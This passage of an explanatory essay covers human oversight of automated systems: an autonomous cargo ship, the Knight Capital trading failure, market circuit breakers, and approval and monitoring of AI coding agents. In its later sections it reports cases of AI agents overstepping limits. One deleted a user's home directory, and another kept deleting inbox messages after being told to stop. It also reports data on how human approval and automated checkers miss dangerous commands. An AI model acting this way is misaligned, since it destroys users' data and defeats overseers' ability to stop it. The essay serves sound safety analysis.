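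The usual argument for keeping an operator is that software does what its makers could specify or train, and a person handles the rest. If a warship orders the cargo ship by radio to leave the area, the operator will understand at once, even if no designer thought of it.

The objection is that an operator who knows only the system's limits is badly prepared to handle an unforeseen failure. Bainbridge argues that operators can invent a strategy for an unusual situation only if they know the process well, and that they develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge sees another irony in training people to follow instructions and then relying on them to supply intelligence. Early automated plants could rely on operators who had once run them by hand, but later generations of operators would not have that experience.

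For the cargo ship, most of that knowledge is about ships, weather and traffic, not about the AI. An ROC that hires former ship's officers today may be in the same position as those early plants, and in twenty years its operators may be people who have never steered a ship. Regular time in command of a ship, or at least in a good simulator, might give them the knowledge they need.

### Alerts triggered by effects

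Designers can also make the operator's job easier by having the ship watch for effects, whatever their cause. A fault breaks at least one of the constraints that an ecological display would show, and software can check those constraints without a list of faults. For the cargo ship, with invented limits:

| Effect | Alert when | Some possible causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of separation | Radar shows a vessel on a collision course with 433 seconds left | Missed detection, bad plan, jammed rudder |
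| Loss of speed | The ship is 2 knots slower than its engine power should make it, for one minute | Rope around the propeller, flooding, soft mud |
| Loss of heading | The ship is 10 degrees off the ordered heading for 30 seconds | Steering fault, strong gusts, software error |
| Loss of position | Two independent position sources differ by 0.2 nautical miles | Jamming, broken antenna, wrong chart setting |

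The last column can be incomplete, because the alert works just as well for a cause nobody has thought of. As with other monitors, though, the measurements must not come from the AI, or an error the AI is confident in could prevent the alert.

Nuclear plants made a similar change to their procedures after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Before then, workers had to diagnose the cause of an accident to find out which steps to take, according to Lochbaum's *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (2016). The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, describes procedures that let operators start responding without first diagnosing the event. These procedures bring the plant to a long-term safe state, where it can stay until experts can intervene.

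This approach can fail when different problems have the same symptoms. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* raises this concern about procedures that concentrate on a few critical safety functions. Suppose the cargo ship loses speed. More power might help against a strong headwind, but it could wreck the shaft if there is a rope around the propeller. The general response, such as reducing power and checking the drift, should therefore do little harm under any of the likely causes.

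Effects also tend to appear later than their causes. The ship can predict 23 minutes ahead that fog will blind its cameras, but the separation alert leaves no time to spare for an operator who needs five minutes. If the radar first picks up a vessel at 2 nautical miles, closing at 27 knots, the ship must start its turn within 133 seconds. So alerts about effects can back up alerts about known causes but can't replace them.

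### Fallbacks, narrower limits and specialists

The failure table doesn't list unforeseen failures, so the ship needs a general rule for them. It should enter whichever fallback state suits the equipment that still works and the water around it, or a last-resort state if no fallback is suitable. The ship can follow this rule without diagnosing the failure, but it must be able to detect whether its engine is responding.

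Narrower limits make the general fallback necessary less often, because a ship that stays in good weather and light traffic meets fewer surprises. They also make the ship's record more informative. By the same arithmetic as for late detections, 3,000 hours without an unforeseen failure, or about four months at sea, would let its owner be 95% confident that the rate is below about one per 1,000 hours. This is weak evidence for so much sailing, and it applies only to the conditions the ship sailed in, so an owner who then doubles the permitted traffic has to start counting again.

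Someone needs to understand the system in depth, but this can be a second tier of specialists rather than the operator, including people who know how the network was trained, what its logs mean and how the control software fits together. If each ship has one unforeseen failure per 1,000 hours, a fleet of 100 would call these specialists about once every ten hours, which a small on-call team could handle. The specialists may need hours to find the cause, so the operator's task is to get the ship into a state that will stay safe that long.

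This division of labour resolves most of the objection about operators who know only the limits, but it doesn't help when a failure requires both a diagnosis and a quick response. A faulty update that affects many ships could also overload the specialists, as the San Francisco power cut overloaded Waymo's staff.

### Knight Capital

Financial markets have had more experience than shipping with failures too fast for people to handle. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes the failure.

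Knight had installed new code on its order router, but a technician missed one of eight servers. That server still held an old function, unused since 2003, and the new code reused the switch that turned that function on. The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares without retesting the rest. When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending orders to the market for each of them, which led to over 4 million trades.

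Starting at about 8:01 that morning, nearly an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the old function. The e-mails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts, didn't show the account's limit and lagged behind when trading was heavy.

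They then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. One attempt removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too.

Forty-five minutes is much longer than most of the deadlines on the cargo ship, but the loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so even an operator who was ready in five minutes would have been very late. Knight had not connected the $2 million limit on the account's total position to anything that could stop trading. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, reaching about $6.65 billion. At that rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted in about a second. If that limit was too tight for ordinary business, a stop at $100 million would have acted in about 40 seconds.

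Such a stop would not have depended on anyone knowing about the old code. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data, and had responded with fixes for that problem. The SEC criticised the firm for not considering controls that would block erroneous orders regardless of which system sent them or why.

### Stop first, ask afterwards

Exchanges have such controls for the market as a whole. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. In testimony to the US Senate on behalf of the exchange operator CME, Duffy (2010) described a 12.75-point fall in about half a second in one of CME's futures markets. CME's system automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price rose by more than 40 points in three minutes.

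FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that official advisers thought the five-second pause had worked well, although one recovery doesn't prove that the pause caused it. The advisers also warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. New orders can arrive in that time, but a person would hardly have time to find out what has happened.

The current American rules for individual shares allow more time. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* explains that the system blocks trades outside a band around the share's recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility* says that the pause gives buyers and sellers time to assess the situation, and that the exchange can extend it by another five minutes. If the whole market falls by 7% or 13%, trading normally stops for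 15 minutes, and after a 20% fall it stops for the day.

These halts suggest a rule for failures where T_DL > T_MR can never hold. By the figures used earlier, even an operator who is already watching needs about 10 seconds. If a failure leaves only five, no alert can help, so reaching the limit has to trigger an automatic stop. Two other conditions then replace the usual one:

time from detection to harm > time the automation needs to stop

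time the stopped state stays tolerable > T_MR + time to decide what to do

The human decides whether and how to restart. Markets normally reopen automatically when the pause ends, but a ship or an order router should stay stopped until someone approves the restart. At Knight, removing the wrong code from a disconnected router would have taken some time but cost very little money.

An automatic stop has to be both fast and safe. The cargo ship takes eight minutes to lose its speed, so if its rudder jams in a narrow channel, stopping the engine won't keep it off the bank, but switching to a second steering system might. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge calls for a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment needed. If that isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. For the cargo ship, this could mean hiring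 a tug for the channel or taking another route.

### Software agents and actions that cannot be undone

An AI agent that carries out software tasks is an AI model with tools to edit files, run commands or send messages. Its failures can be both unforeseen and too fast for a human to stop, because nobody can list everything it might do, and it can delete a folder long before its user has read the command.

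Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, which the same symbol stands for. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was unrecoverable. People are more likely to report serious damage than minor problems, so this figure is weak evidence of how often agents do permanent damage.

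Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions taken in ordinary use by agents built on the company's models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. One of the company's own AI models made these judgements, looking at each action in isolation. At that rate, asking about only the irreversible actions in a 500-action session would mean about four prompts instead of 500.

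Requiring approval before an irreversible action is a handover limit placed on the action instead of the surroundings. It has a great advantage over a limit at sea because the agent can usually wait. An unsent email does no harm, so the operator has no deadline for responding, though they can still make the wrong decision.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents that run scientific computing jobs. The agent can read freely and edit files in the user's project folders, but it has to ask before changing anything else or submitting a job.

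It can be hard to tell from a command whether its effects are reversible. A routine instruction to build a program may also change files elsewhere on the computer, and the approval prompt shows only the instruction. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds all changes until the user accepts them. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. This makes many irreversible actions reversible, but it can't recall an email or a leaked password, so actions that could send an email or expose a password still need approval beforehand.

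### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many requests tend to stop reading them. This approval fatigue is the same problem that false alarms cause in a control room, and researchers have measured it in users of coding agents.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are safe, so that figure could be harmless, but an experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more worrying. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which the testers rejected only 13.6% of the time. They rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

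An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the checker missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. These testers failed 86% of the time, compared with the 10% usually assumed for process operators, so their approval could earn almost no credit in a safety case. However, the testers weren't protecting their own work, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the checker. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

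Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not significant. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were less careful than those who didn't, perhaps because they used agents more, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for use. The survey relied on developers' own accounts of their habits.

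Experienced users also rely less on approvals. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The company interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving instead of growing trust. Most interruptions probably had little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections.

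Interrupting an AI system works for slow, reversible mistakes, but it can't protect against a deletion that takes a second. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. An instruction to the model limits what it can do only if other software enforces it.

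Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily make people more careful with those that remain. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some approved every action individually, while others first wrote rules marking actions as "allow", "ask" or "never". The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among the people who wrote them. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unwanted actions when asked. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to cause much fatigue.

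What people are asked to approve may matter more. Claude Code users reject 39% of the *plans* that the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may reject plans because they want a different design rather than because they have spotted a danger, so the comparison doesn't measure safety. But a plan does give them something they can judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask users to approve a plan instead of each step. With this approach, software has to check that the agent's actions stay within the approved plan, and still ask separately about anything irreversible. The prompt should state the effect plainly, for example "Permanently deletes 2,140 customer records; no backup exists".

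An ROC could create the same habit by having operators confirm every routine course change. They may have clicked "carry out" several hundred times before the AI proposes a bad one.

### When an update moves the limits

The written limits for the cargo ship might allow it to sail alone in visibility above 6 nautical miles with at most three vessels nearby, but the real limits are the conditions in which its network detects vessels early enough. Testing can show whether the two match, but only for the version tested. Retraining can change any of the network's millions of parameters, so a new version may be better on average but worse at something the old one did well. If it now detects some vessels at 4 nautical miles instead of 6, T_DL shrinks as much as it did when the ship lost a radar, even though the written limits haven't changed.

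Improving the checker in Claude Code also caused some new errors. After outside testers found weaknesses, Anthropic strengthened the checker and had them test it again on attacks it had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

That was a good trade because the old version missed a fair number of attacks. It would be a bad one for a detector that already works well. Suppose the ship's old network misses 1% of vessels, and an update has the same two effects. The new miss rate is

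0.5 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.5%

The update has fixed half the known misses and made the ship more than twice as likely to miss a vessel.

An average score can hide such losses, so testers should run both versions on the same saved encounters and compare the results case by case. If an update breaks 2% of the cases that used to work, testers need a representative sample of 149 of those cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss. If it breaks 0.1%, they need about 3,000. They also need separate test sets for small wooden boats and other rare hazards, because a general sample will contain too few of them.

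Alert thresholds also need rechecking when a new network replaces the old one. A confidence score of 0.7 may not mean what it did before, and a conformal threshold calibrated on the old network loses its guarantee. Operators also have to relearn the system's weaknesses. An officer who has learned that the system does badly in sleet may be watching for the wrong weakness after the update.

Until the tests are complete, the owner can run the new version alongside the old one without letting it steer, then try it on one ship with tighter limits. Each ship should report which version it is running. Nobody at Knight had checked whether all eight servers had the new code, and the staff wrongly believed that they did.
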